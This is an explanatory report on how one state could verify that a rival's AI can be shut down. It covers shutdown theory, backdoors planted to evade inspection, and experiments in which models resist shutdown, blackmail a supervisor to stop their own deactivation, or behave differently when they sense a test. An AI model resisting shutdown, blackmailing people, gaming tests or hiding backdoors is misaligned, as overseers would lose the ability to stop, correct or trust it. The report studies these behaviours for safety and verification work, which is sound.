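# Confirming that a rival state's AI can be stopped: model behaviour compared with power, network and chip cutoffs

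## The two claims and what a rival would need to see

On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and both governments spoke afterwards of human control over artificial intelligence. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reports that he had asked for much the same at the White House eight weeks earlier.

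In Washington the next day, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". Nobody has announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, but on a narrower point. He told CNBC that the presidents wanted humans to take part in any military decision that involves AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

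Neither government has published a way to check any of this. By 20 November Washington had not released its own account of the talks, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted the following week that the military understanding had not appeared in any written statement ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred word for AI). China's foreign ministry mentioned human control but no limits on military systems. Washington has not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found no public explanation of how anyone would monitor compliance. The two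 governments do have a dialogue on AI, which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They have also agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. But Trump told the summit that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. That leaves little room for an international inspectorate, though it does not rule out an arrangement between the two states alone.

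The phrase "human control" is also vague. Bessent's rule is about who authorises an attack. A state could follow it, with an officer approving every strike, and still run a system that nobody could switch off once it began to do something else. Shutdownability, people's ability to stop an AI system when they decide to, is a separate property, and a state can claim it in two different ways.

### The model-level claim and the infrastructure-level claim

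A host state runs an advanced AI system and declares that people can stop it. A rival, the inspecting state, wants to confirm this without taking the host's word for it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements, calls the two parties the Prover and the Verifier. It notes that some agreements put each state in both roles, so an inspecting state should expect to grant whatever access it demands.

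A trained AI model is physically a file containing the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, and it takes far less hardware than training. Both usually happen in a data center, a building that houses large numbers of chips along with the power supply, cooling and network connections they need. Attestation is a cryptographically signed report from a chip, covering only what that chip is or what it is running. The chip signs with a secret key that its maker placed inside it, so a distant reader can tell that the report came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way.

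The model-level claim is that the model itself accepts shutdown and does not try to prevent it. "Accepts" describes the model's conduct, not its feelings. If the claim is true, a model that an operator orders to stop does not disable the stop command, copy its weights elsewhere or mislead the operator about what is still running.

An infrastructure-level claim is the claim that people can stop the system by cutting off its chips, power or network, whatever the model does. Cutoffs are the devices and procedures for doing this, and they range from withdrawing a chip's permission to compute to opening the circuit breaker for a whole building.

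The words "whatever the model does" cover a model that interferes with the software controlling the breakers, or that copies its weights to another site before the power is cut. Taken strictly, then, the infrastructure-level claim is about every machine that could hold the weights, and a host state that shows inspectors one reliable circuit breaker has supported only a small part of it.

Either claim can be false while the other is true. A model with no tendency to resist will keep running if its operators have lost access to the machines it runs on, and a model that would resist can still be stopped if the power is cut first and no other copy exists. The claims also need different kinds of evidence. The model-level claim is a prediction about how software will behave in circumstances that may never have arisen, while much of the infrastructure-level claim is about buildings, cables and chips.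 Harack and colleagues argue that states can place verifiable controls on chips more easily than on data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, because chips are physical objects. This makes the infrastructure-level claim the more promising place for an inspecting state to start, but checking the infrastructure is not enough, since the weights are not tied to any particular chip and can be moved elsewhere.

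### What "it can be stopped" may mean

Suppose the host state runs its model at two declared sites, meaning data centers it has reported to the inspecting state. It also has an unreported backup site that can take over the work when the other two stop. A host-state official who says the AI "can be stopped" could mean any of the following.

1. A means of stopping exists. Each declared site has a breaker that cuts power to the chips, and the breaker works. Engineers can demonstrate this in advance by opening it while inspectors watch.
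2. Someone will use it in time. A person with the authority to act has to notice the trouble, decide, and reach the operators before the harm spreads. Drills and a written chain of command count for something, but on the day the host state may have strong reasons to hesitate. The system may be running its air defences, or helping it through a crisis with the inspecting state.
3. The system has in fact stopped. Both declared sites are dark. If the backup site has picked up the work, as its designers intended, the model is still answering requests from a building that the inspecting state has never heard of.

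A state can therefore truthfully announce that its breaker works even if using it would not stop the AI system. Neither the model-level claim nor the infrastructure-level claim is evidence that an official will act in time. That depends on the host state's institutions and on what it would lose by stopping, which inspecting chips or models will not reveal.

Confirming that the system has stopped is also hard because the inspecting state needs proof that no copy is running anywhere. Finding idle data centers, however many, cannot prove this, since a single copy running elsewhere would make the claim false. Harack and colleagues count the difficulty of proving a negative among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements. Timing is also a problem, because inspectors can examine a breaker in a quiet month but can confirm an actual stop only during or after the emergency, when the host state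 will be least willing to have foreigners in its data centers.

### Why a rival would care, and why it would doubt the claim

A state has reason to care whether a rival can stop its own AI, because the harm from a loss of control could cross borders. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a 2024 warning in the journal *Science* that misuse or loss of control of advanced AI could lead to large-scale cyber, nuclear or biological disasters, and notes that geography would not contain such risks. Much smaller incidents have already crossed borders. Bots belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, got into an Australian government portal and several US government sites, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* in the Brazilian magazine Veja. These intrusions were far from catastrophic, but the Australian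 government could not shut the bots down itself and depended on OpenAI to do so.

So the inspecting state has an interest in the host state's cutoffs, but also good reason to disbelieve what it hears about them. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse call this the assurance dilemma, in which two adversaries may both want an agreement but neither can tell whether the other will keep it. They quote Vice President JD Vance, who was asked in an interview whether the United States would pause frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too.

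The same reasoning applies to stopping an AI system as to pausing one. To keep a system stoppable, the host state has to give up spare sites outside the scheme, put up with interruptions from drills and false alarms, and hold back from deploying the system where no cutoff can reach it. If both states accept these limits, both are safer. If only the inspecting state does, the host state gets a system that is harder to interrupt and a rival that has restricted itself. Harack and colleagues compare the general situation to the prisoner's dilemma, the game theory model in which each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both cheat than if they both cooperate. Verification can make cooperation possible because it lets each side see whether the other is cheating before relying on it.

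The comparison is not exact for shutdown, because a host state that loses control of its AI is likely to be the first victim and so has its own reason to maintain a working cutoff. A state with a banned missile has no comparable reason to get rid of it. But the host state has no reason to let a rival learn where the cutoff is or how to trigger it. It also wants its military and government systems to survive an enemy's attempt to turn them off, and the backup sites that keep them running would also obstruct a shutdown. An honest host state and a cheating one may therefore build much the same backup sites, so the inspecting state cannot infer bad faith from their existence.

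An inspecting state has to worry that the host state could be sincere but wrong, as well as that it could be lying. Sincere error is a particular danger with the model-level claim, because the host state's own engineers may not know how their model would respond to a real order to stop.

### Four tests for a checkable claim

A plausible claim is not enough for an inspecting state. Four tests determine whether the state can check the claim or must take it on trust.

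*The inspecting state can observe it from outside*, meaning that its evidence does not rest on the host state's word. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, and weapons need much higher enrichment than power stations do. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that inspectors in a data center would find it far harder to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work, because computations leave no physical traces. A shutdown is somewhat easier to check, since a large site that has lost power differs physically from one that is running. Harack and colleagues note that satellite images and intelligence work can also give a state a broad picture of a rival's computing and power infrastructure. They think such one-sided methods are of limited use for learning what the chips are computing, and that this requires the host state's cooperation.

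*It covers every copy.* Model weights can be copied like any file, so a cutoff that works at one site doesn't show that copies elsewhere can be stopped. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, so any rules on development must cover small facilities as well as large ones. A shutdown must reach even smaller facilities, because a host state can keep an existing model running with much less hardware than training took. Valid attestations from declared chips are no evidence about chips the host state never declared.

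*It is slow or conspicuous to reverse.* An operator who cuts power by opening a breaker can restore it just as easily. In the nuclear case, inspectors set the frequency of their visits by a state's breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. For a stopped AI, the equivalent is restart time, which is how long the host state would need to bring the system back, at the same site or another. It also matters whether anyone abroad would notice the restart. If the restart time is an hour and inspectors come every month, each visit confirms very little. Model-level claims have a similar problem, because a host state could show inspectors one set of weights and load a different set the same day.

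*Checking it does not expose secrets that the host state will not give up.* These secrets include the model's weights and its military uses. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which a state believes that the openness needed to prove compliance makes it less safe. They regard this as the central political obstacle to some of the agreements they study. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, discussing chips that report their activity to an outside authority, say that states may refuse any arrangement that reveals details of their computing to an adversary. Checking shutdown adds a further difficulty, because an inspecting state that knows exactly how to stop the system also knows how to attack it.

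The tests conflict with one another. The simplest way to show that a cutoff covers every copy is to hand over a complete list of sites, including backups, but a military planner could use that list to choose targets. Detailed observation of a data center satisfies the first test but makes the fourth harder to satisfy. A workable scheme has to show the inspecting state that the system is off, and that it is off everywhere, while revealing very little else.

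Harack and colleagues are fairly hopeful that schemes of this kind are possible, even on pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and the use of AI by armies and intelligence agencies. They judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Agreements on detecting and responding to computational emergencies are closer to the purpose of a shutdown promise. They judge that states could not verify these today either, and only "maybe" could after five years. Both ratings are about computation in general. A claim limited to power and network connections at known sites may be easier to check than either rating suggests, and a claim about how a model will behave is probably harder.

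## Formal arguments about models that accept shutdown

An inspecting state cannot watch how a rival's model would respond to a real order to stop, so it might hope for a proof that the model would comply. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on proofs of roughly this kind for about a decade. They describe an idealised agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal), specify rules for how it chooses, and work out whether it would interfere with its off switch. In this literature, an agent "prefers" what it reliably chooses.

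### Conditions for accepting shutdown

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues used the word "corrigible" for an agent that accepts correction by the people who run it. Their four conditions, as Thorstad (2026) restates them in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, are that the agent:

1. tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
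3. tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) addresses the narrower problem of turning an agent off. The agent must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Without the last requirement the problem would be easy, since a system that does nothing is simple to stop. But if the only stoppable agents were useless, developers might build useful ones that nobody can stop.

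Soares and colleagues also wanted these properties to carry over to any new agents the system creates. Thornley's version drops that requirement, though it counts an agent copying itself to another server as preventing shutdown. The difference matters to a state worried about copies at other sites.

### Why a capable agent would tamper with the button

Suppose an agent built to discover facts expects its operators to press its shutdown button with 90% probability, and tampering would lower that to 10%. If tampering has no downside for the agent, and it prefers what it would get by continuing to run over what it would get by stopping, tampering makes its preferred outcome more likely. Thornley proves that an agent in this position will reliably tamper if it satisfies six conditions. Under the same conditions, an agent that prefers stopping will reliably try to make someone press the button.

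Only an agent that violates at least one of the conditions can be relied on not to interfere with the shutdown button. Thornley considers each condition and finds none whose violation would clearly help.

| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Would breaking it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available | Perhaps. Stuart Armstrong proposed adjusting the agent's goal so that it is always indifferent to the button, but Soares and colleagues found ways in which such agents still fail |
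| Backward induction | It looks at least one step ahead and predicts its own later choices | An agent without this foresight would hardly be useful |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | It gives no weight to the tampering itself, only to what follows | The natural candidate, but nobody knows how to confirm it |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between outcomes it ranks equally makes no difference to it | Thornley cannot see how |
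| Transitivity | If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z | Thornley cannot see how |
| Better chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y | Any sensible action under uncertainty seems to need it |

The proof applies only if the agent has some preference about the button, and Thornley argues that a useful agent usually will. For example, suppose there are six short runs, one for each number of facts the agent could discover from zero to five, and six long runs with the same totals. A useful agent prefers more facts to fewer among runs of equal length. If it is exactly indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four to the short run with three. So each short run can tie with at most one long run, and the agent has a preference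 in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs. This step also assumes completeness, meaning that between any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

Tampering to prevent shutdown normally takes resources, if only time. Thornley argues that a useful agent has to be patient, and that a patient agent will give up those resources. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts in the next step than 50 in this one. Then, given completeness, transitivity and a few similar assumptions, it will also give up the 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101.

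The example can include probabilities if we assume the agent maximises the expected number of facts, which is a stronger assumption than Thornley needs. If the agent leaves the button alone, it gets 50 facts now and a 10% chance of 101 more, or 60.1 on average. If it spends the first step tampering, it gets nothing now and a 90% chance of 101, or 90.9 on average, so it tampers. If tampering lowered the chance of shutdown only to 50%, the average would be 50.5 and the agent would leave the button alone. Operators could in principle deter tampering by making the agent give up more to do it, but the more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

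Developers could try to train the agent to avoid tampering for its own sake, but Thornley argues that they would struggle to confirm they had succeeded. An inspecting state would face the same problem. Developers can penalise an agent for blocking the operators' access to the shutdown button until it stops, but they cannot then tell whether it has learned a general aversion to tampering or only an aversion to the methods they penalised. In the second case, it might still build a decoy button, mislead the operators or enlist another agent. Even a general aversion might be too weak to hold when the agent meets an unusually good opportunity to tamper.

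### Deferring to someone who knows better

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason for an agent to leave its off switch alone even without a special aversion to disabling it. In the paper's model, a robot aims to do what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off.

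Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to a human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the decision of a human who judges correctly, the human will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way.

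The argument weakens if the human makes mistakes. In the same example, waiting is no longer the robot's best choice once the human decides wrongly more than 40% of the time. If the robot is 95% sure that its plan is good, the threshold falls to 5%. If it is certain, any chance of human error makes it act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the child switch it off.

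Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, again find that an AI system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each side can hold private information, and an AI may do best by not deferring, even to a perfectly rational human. Giving either side more information can make the AI defer more or less.

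A more capable model will presumably be more confident in its plans and better at spotting its operators' errors, so it would have less incentive to accept shutdown. This would worry a rival state, which would most want shutdown to work on the most capable models.

### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad accepts Thornley's other conditions for the sake of argument and disputes one, the agent's indifference to its own tampering. His example is a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference depends on whether it has been told to drop the food. Thornley's agent has received no request when it decides whether to tamper, so the theorem does not cover the most important case, in which a human has asked the agent to stop and the agent knows it.

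A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, which is also why the robot in the off-switch game defers. The request also makes tampering an act of disobedience. An agent that gives weight to human wishes will not be indifferent between obeying and disobeying, even if everything afterwards goes the same way. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem leads to a catastrophe only if one also assumes that the agent is badly confused about human wishes or largely unconcerned with them. Thornley's case that perfect alignment is hard does not establish either of these extreme assumptions.

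This is a good objection to the claim that capable agents will resist shutdown by default, but it is much less reassuring to an inspecting state. Thorstad's agent obeys only because it cares about human wishes and trusts the request, and the inspecting state would have to confirm both. Trust is a particular problem in a military system, because an order to stop during a crisis could come from an enemy who has broken into the operators' network. A model that allows for this has a reason to doubt the order, much as the robot has a reason to doubt an unreliable human.

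### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The theorems showing that agents have incentives to resist or seek shutdown all assume that an agent's preferences are complete. Thornley and several co-authors have tried to build agents with incomplete preferences. Their agent has ordinary preferences between runs of the same length and none between runs of different lengths. In practice, it picks a run length at random and then does as well as it can within that length. Thornley has argued that, under some further conditions, such an agent will never give up anything to change when it is shut down.

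Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents towards this pattern with an unusual reward. The agent repeats the same small task many times without any memory of its earlier attempts. Each time it receives

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

where c is the value of the coins it collected, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, k is the number of run lengths on offer, i is the number of the attempt and a is how often it has already chosen this length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths available, an agent that chose the long run on its first two attempts has its reward multiplied by 0.9 if it does so again on the third, and by about 1.11 if it switches to the short run. Since it cannot remember what it chose before, the best it can do is to choose at random.

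The first trials used simple agents in small grid puzzles. Cullen and colleagues later tested neural-network agents on 200 grids the agents had not seen in training. The agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for how randomly they chose between run lengths. They also collected 11% to 18% more of the coins available for the run length they chose than agents trained on ordinary rewards did.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, which the team posted on the forum LessWrong, covers two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training cut Qwen's probability of choosing the longer run from 99.5% to 49%. In a harder test, with 500 prompts of a kind not used in training, each model could delay shutdown by accepting a lower score for every possible run length. Training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama. Before training,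 delay was each model's most likely choice on more than half the prompts, and afterwards it almost never was. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when delay was plainly the better choice, so it had not learned exactly the intended rule.

A probability of 0.30 is well above zero, and the tests were multiple-choice questions put to small models. The results show that training can move a model towards the theory's condition, but not that any model satisfies it, as the proof requires.

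The design also sacrifices some usefulness. Thorstad describes a grid in which a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins, but an agent with no preference about run length presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness relative to the length chosen, so their scores do not include this loss, and they leave testing usefulness in the everyday sense to future work. A host state would have to count the loss as a drawback of keeping its system stoppable.

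The design also does not guarantee that an agent won't create further agents, as one author conceded in the comments on the LessWrong post. The author added that exact copies would share the same lack of preference, and that the agent would not give up anything to make them in secret. This could somewhat reassure an inspecting state if it knew that the original agent satisfied the condition.

### What a proof would be worth to an inspecting state

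All these results show that an agent will behave in a certain way if it satisfies certain conditions. The inspecting state has only a file of weights that the host state says is the right one, and nothing in the file is labelled as a preference about run length. The inspecting state would have to infer one from the model's choices, and any finite set of tests covers only some of the situations the model could meet. Thornley notes that confidence that an agent will not tamper can be no higher than confidence that it breaks at least one of the theorem's conditions. For a foreign model, that confidence rests on behavioural tests, so the mathematics cannot raise it above what the tests support.

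This limit applies even to an honest host state. If the state is dishonest, or if an honest state has a saboteur inside it, someone may also have built the model to pass the tests.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a model's trainer can hide a backdoor in it, a mechanism that changes the model's output when the input carries a secret trigger. In the paper's example, a bank pays a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The model performs well on every test the bank runs, but the contractor can get any application approved by altering a few of its digits.

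Their method for planting such a backdoor works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can forge one. The contractor adds a signature check that runs alongside the original model and treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the check sets the output. Otherwise the original model does. A tester without the key cannot find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, however cleverly they choose inputs, because finding one would mean forging a signature. The guarantee assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

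An inspector allowed to read the weights might notice the signature check, since this construction does not hide it. But Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors designed to stay hidden from an inspector who reads all the weights and training data. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the initial random numbers. Telling a tampered network from a clean one would then require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. One version relies on the lattice problems that underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

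These results have substantial limits. Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors that stay undetected under a full reading of the weights only for networks with a single hidden layer, and they call these a proof of concept. They leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the long further training that large networks normally undergo. Their results concern classifiers, not systems that plan and act over many steps, though a model that either obeys or ignores a stop order is in effect classifying that order. Goldwasser and colleagues also suspect that backdoors planted by adding bad examples to the training data would be detectable. The existence of a method is not evidence that any state has used it.

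Still, this weakens the model-level claim, because an inspecting state could see a model accept a million stop orders and learn nothing about how it would respond to one that carries the trigger. A few rounds of retraining would not necessarily remove the trigger, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that standard training leaves it unchanged. Adding random noise to the inputs can disable a trigger, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes.

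Another suggestion is to check the training itself, using random numbers that either come from the verifier or are proven not to be rigged. This takes considerably more computation than ordinary training. The two rival states would also have to agree on the training procedure before training began, and the host state may count that procedure among its most valuable secrets. If the model is already running, the host state would probably have to train it again from the start.

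## Experiments on whether models accept shutdown

No proof covers the specific weights a rival is running, so an inspecting state that wants to check a claim about the model's behaviour has to rely on tests. In a typical test, researchers give a model a task, tell it partway through that it must stop, and count how often it carries on. The published tests use commercial models, and the models a government runs for itself may behave differently.

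### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI agents, asked thirteen leading models to solve maths problems. Each model had to run a command to get the next problem, and partway through it learned that running the command again would shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

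At this stage the models had been told to finish the problems but had not been told to allow a shutdown, so Thorstad finds the result unsurprising. Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply. Resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its current task lowered its resistance to 67%. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown ahead of everything else it had been asked to do.

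Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophes from this result. Nothing in the task could do serious harm, it is one study of one task, most of the resistance came from a single model, and clearer instructions weaken the effect. The third reason is less reassuring to an inspecting state than to a philosopher asking about AI in general, because the state is worried about one particular model. Until it tests that model, it cannot know whether the model behaves more like GPT-5 or Grok 4.

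In the 2025 Google DeepMind post *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and measured the effect of clearer instructions. They used a stricter measure, counting anything except going straight to the shutdown as a failure, even trying to hand in finished answers first. With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 episodes. When the instructions warned that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply, it complied in 84%. When they also put shutdown above every other instruction and explained how to comply, it complied in 100%.

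Gemini still complied every time when it was told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clarified wording, in 500 episodes each. All three models did the same when the shutdown order came after they had submitted their answers.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were mostly trying to finish the job and did not know which instruction took priority. They do not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, and they do not claim that their wording would work in other settings. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than theirs, even in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version of the test. A commenter on the post objected that a model is already reasoning in a worrying way if it works out that staying on will help it finish its task. The commenter added that developers cannot write instructions in advance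 against every harmful shortcut.

For an inspecting state, the motive matters less than how much a few sentences changed the result. The host state writes the instructions its model runs under. It could show inspectors a model that complies every time, then run the same weights under vaguer instructions and get something closer to 7%, even without intending to cheat. Inspectors would therefore need to know the instructions in use as well as the weights.

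### Blackmail in a fictional company

A model can also resist shutdown by pressuring the people who would stop it. In a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

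The scenario gave the model both a threat and a means of blackmail, a combination that seldom arises so neatly in real offices. The result is evidence that a model can behave this way, but not of how often one would. It still bears on both of a host state's claims, that its model will accept shutdown and that its cutoffs work, because even a perfect circuit breaker is no use if the model has frightened or misled the official who should open it.

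Anthropic has since run further simulations on models from six developers, including its own Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It distinguishes cases where a model pursues its own aim against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model, from cases where it does something harmful because a user asked. The second problem is easy to miss when testing whether a model accepts shutdown, because a perfectly obedient model would stop when its operators told it to, but would also help them hide a running copy from inspectors on request.

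### Tests of 2026 models

Newer models have replaced all of those in the maths test, and few published shutdown tests cover the replacements. The broadest is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which covers seven models. The researchers inserted a stop order into recordings of AI agents at work and had each model respond. They drew 50 recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, in which they do jobs by typing commands; and SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between programmers and coding assistants. They tested six wordings of the order at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials.

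A model may have reason to doubt that a stop order is genuine, so Biyani and colleagues signed each order digitally and let the model ask to have the signature checked before answering. They also ran a smaller set of trials with unsigned orders, and another in which they planted a false order in files the model read while working and the correct response was to carry on.

| Model (developer) | Failed to comply, signed order, SWE-bench | Failed to comply, signed order, Terminal-Bench | Failed to comply, unsigned order, Terminal-Bench | Stopped by a planted order |
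|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 0.9% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 3.6% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 0.3% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.6% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.1% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

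The signature made a large difference to some models. Fable 5 never refused a signed order on Terminal-Bench, but failed to comply with 23% of unsigned ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with most orders of every kind, including false ones. No host state would want to run a military system that an enemy could halt by planting a sentence in a file, so it would probably insist on signed orders. That would complicate testing, because inspectors would need the host state to sign their orders, and it would then know when a test was under way.

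Some failures remained even with signatures. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the model had asked for a check and learned the order was genuine. Unfinished work was a common reason. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed one order and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a completed fix.

The published rates also leave out replies that neither stopped nor carried on, but an inspecting state would care about the share that stopped. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 has a failure rate of 0%, but it stopped in 93.9% of trials because the other 6.1% of its replies did neither. DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped in only 71.5%.

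Biyani and colleagues acknowledge gaps in what their method can detect. A model that talked its operator out of ever sending a stop order would get a perfect score. The trials cover only programming work, and they test whether a model puts a goal in its instructions ahead of stopping, not whether it picked up some other goal in training. They also record a model's decision to stop without checking that any running program ended.

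### Evaluation awareness

All these tests assume that a model behaves in a trial as it would in use. That assumption may fail if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Some models mention this in the reasoning they write before answering. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment, in a third of the episodes where Gemini failed to comply, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. So suspicion of a test can accompany bad behaviour as well as good.

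The best-known measurement of how often a model remarks that it is being tested comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. While training o3, OpenAI used a long stretch of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers, to make the model more capable. According to OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), the share of alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in which o3 remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stretch. OpenAI had not trained it on alignment tests. The rate stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not become suspicious of everything.

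OpenAI also found related reasoning in real use, but rarely. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. The comparison is rough because these rates are for different models and for a broader category, any reasoning about hidden grading or oversight.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, describes two experiments on whether a model's remarks about being tested affect its behaviour. The model misbehaved covertly more often when researchers deleted its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they inserted such reasoning. Neither change eliminated the behaviour or made it universal, and Hobbhahn did not know why. He also asked how far to trust the 80% of tests in which the model made no such remark. Later evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized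 Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or deleting these remarks had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

A model may recognise a test even if its output doesn't mention it. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether a model will falsify log entries to avoid a penalty. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, misbehaviour in this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about hidden graders fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its guesses about the graders. An inspecting state that saw only the 0.7% figure would not know about this uncertainty.

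Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for recognition of tests inside six models with public weights. They built a simple detector that uses a model's internal activity to score how test-like a prompt appears to the model. In every model, at the location where the detector worked best, it ranked a test prompt as more test-like than a real user's message more than 70% of the time. Yet the models almost never mentioned a test, and the detector's score poorly predicted which prompts would lead them to mention one. For four of the six models, the link was no stronger than for a detector based on a random direction in the model's internal activity. The test prompts and users' messages may also differ in style, so the detector may be picking up those differences as well as any recognition of being tested.

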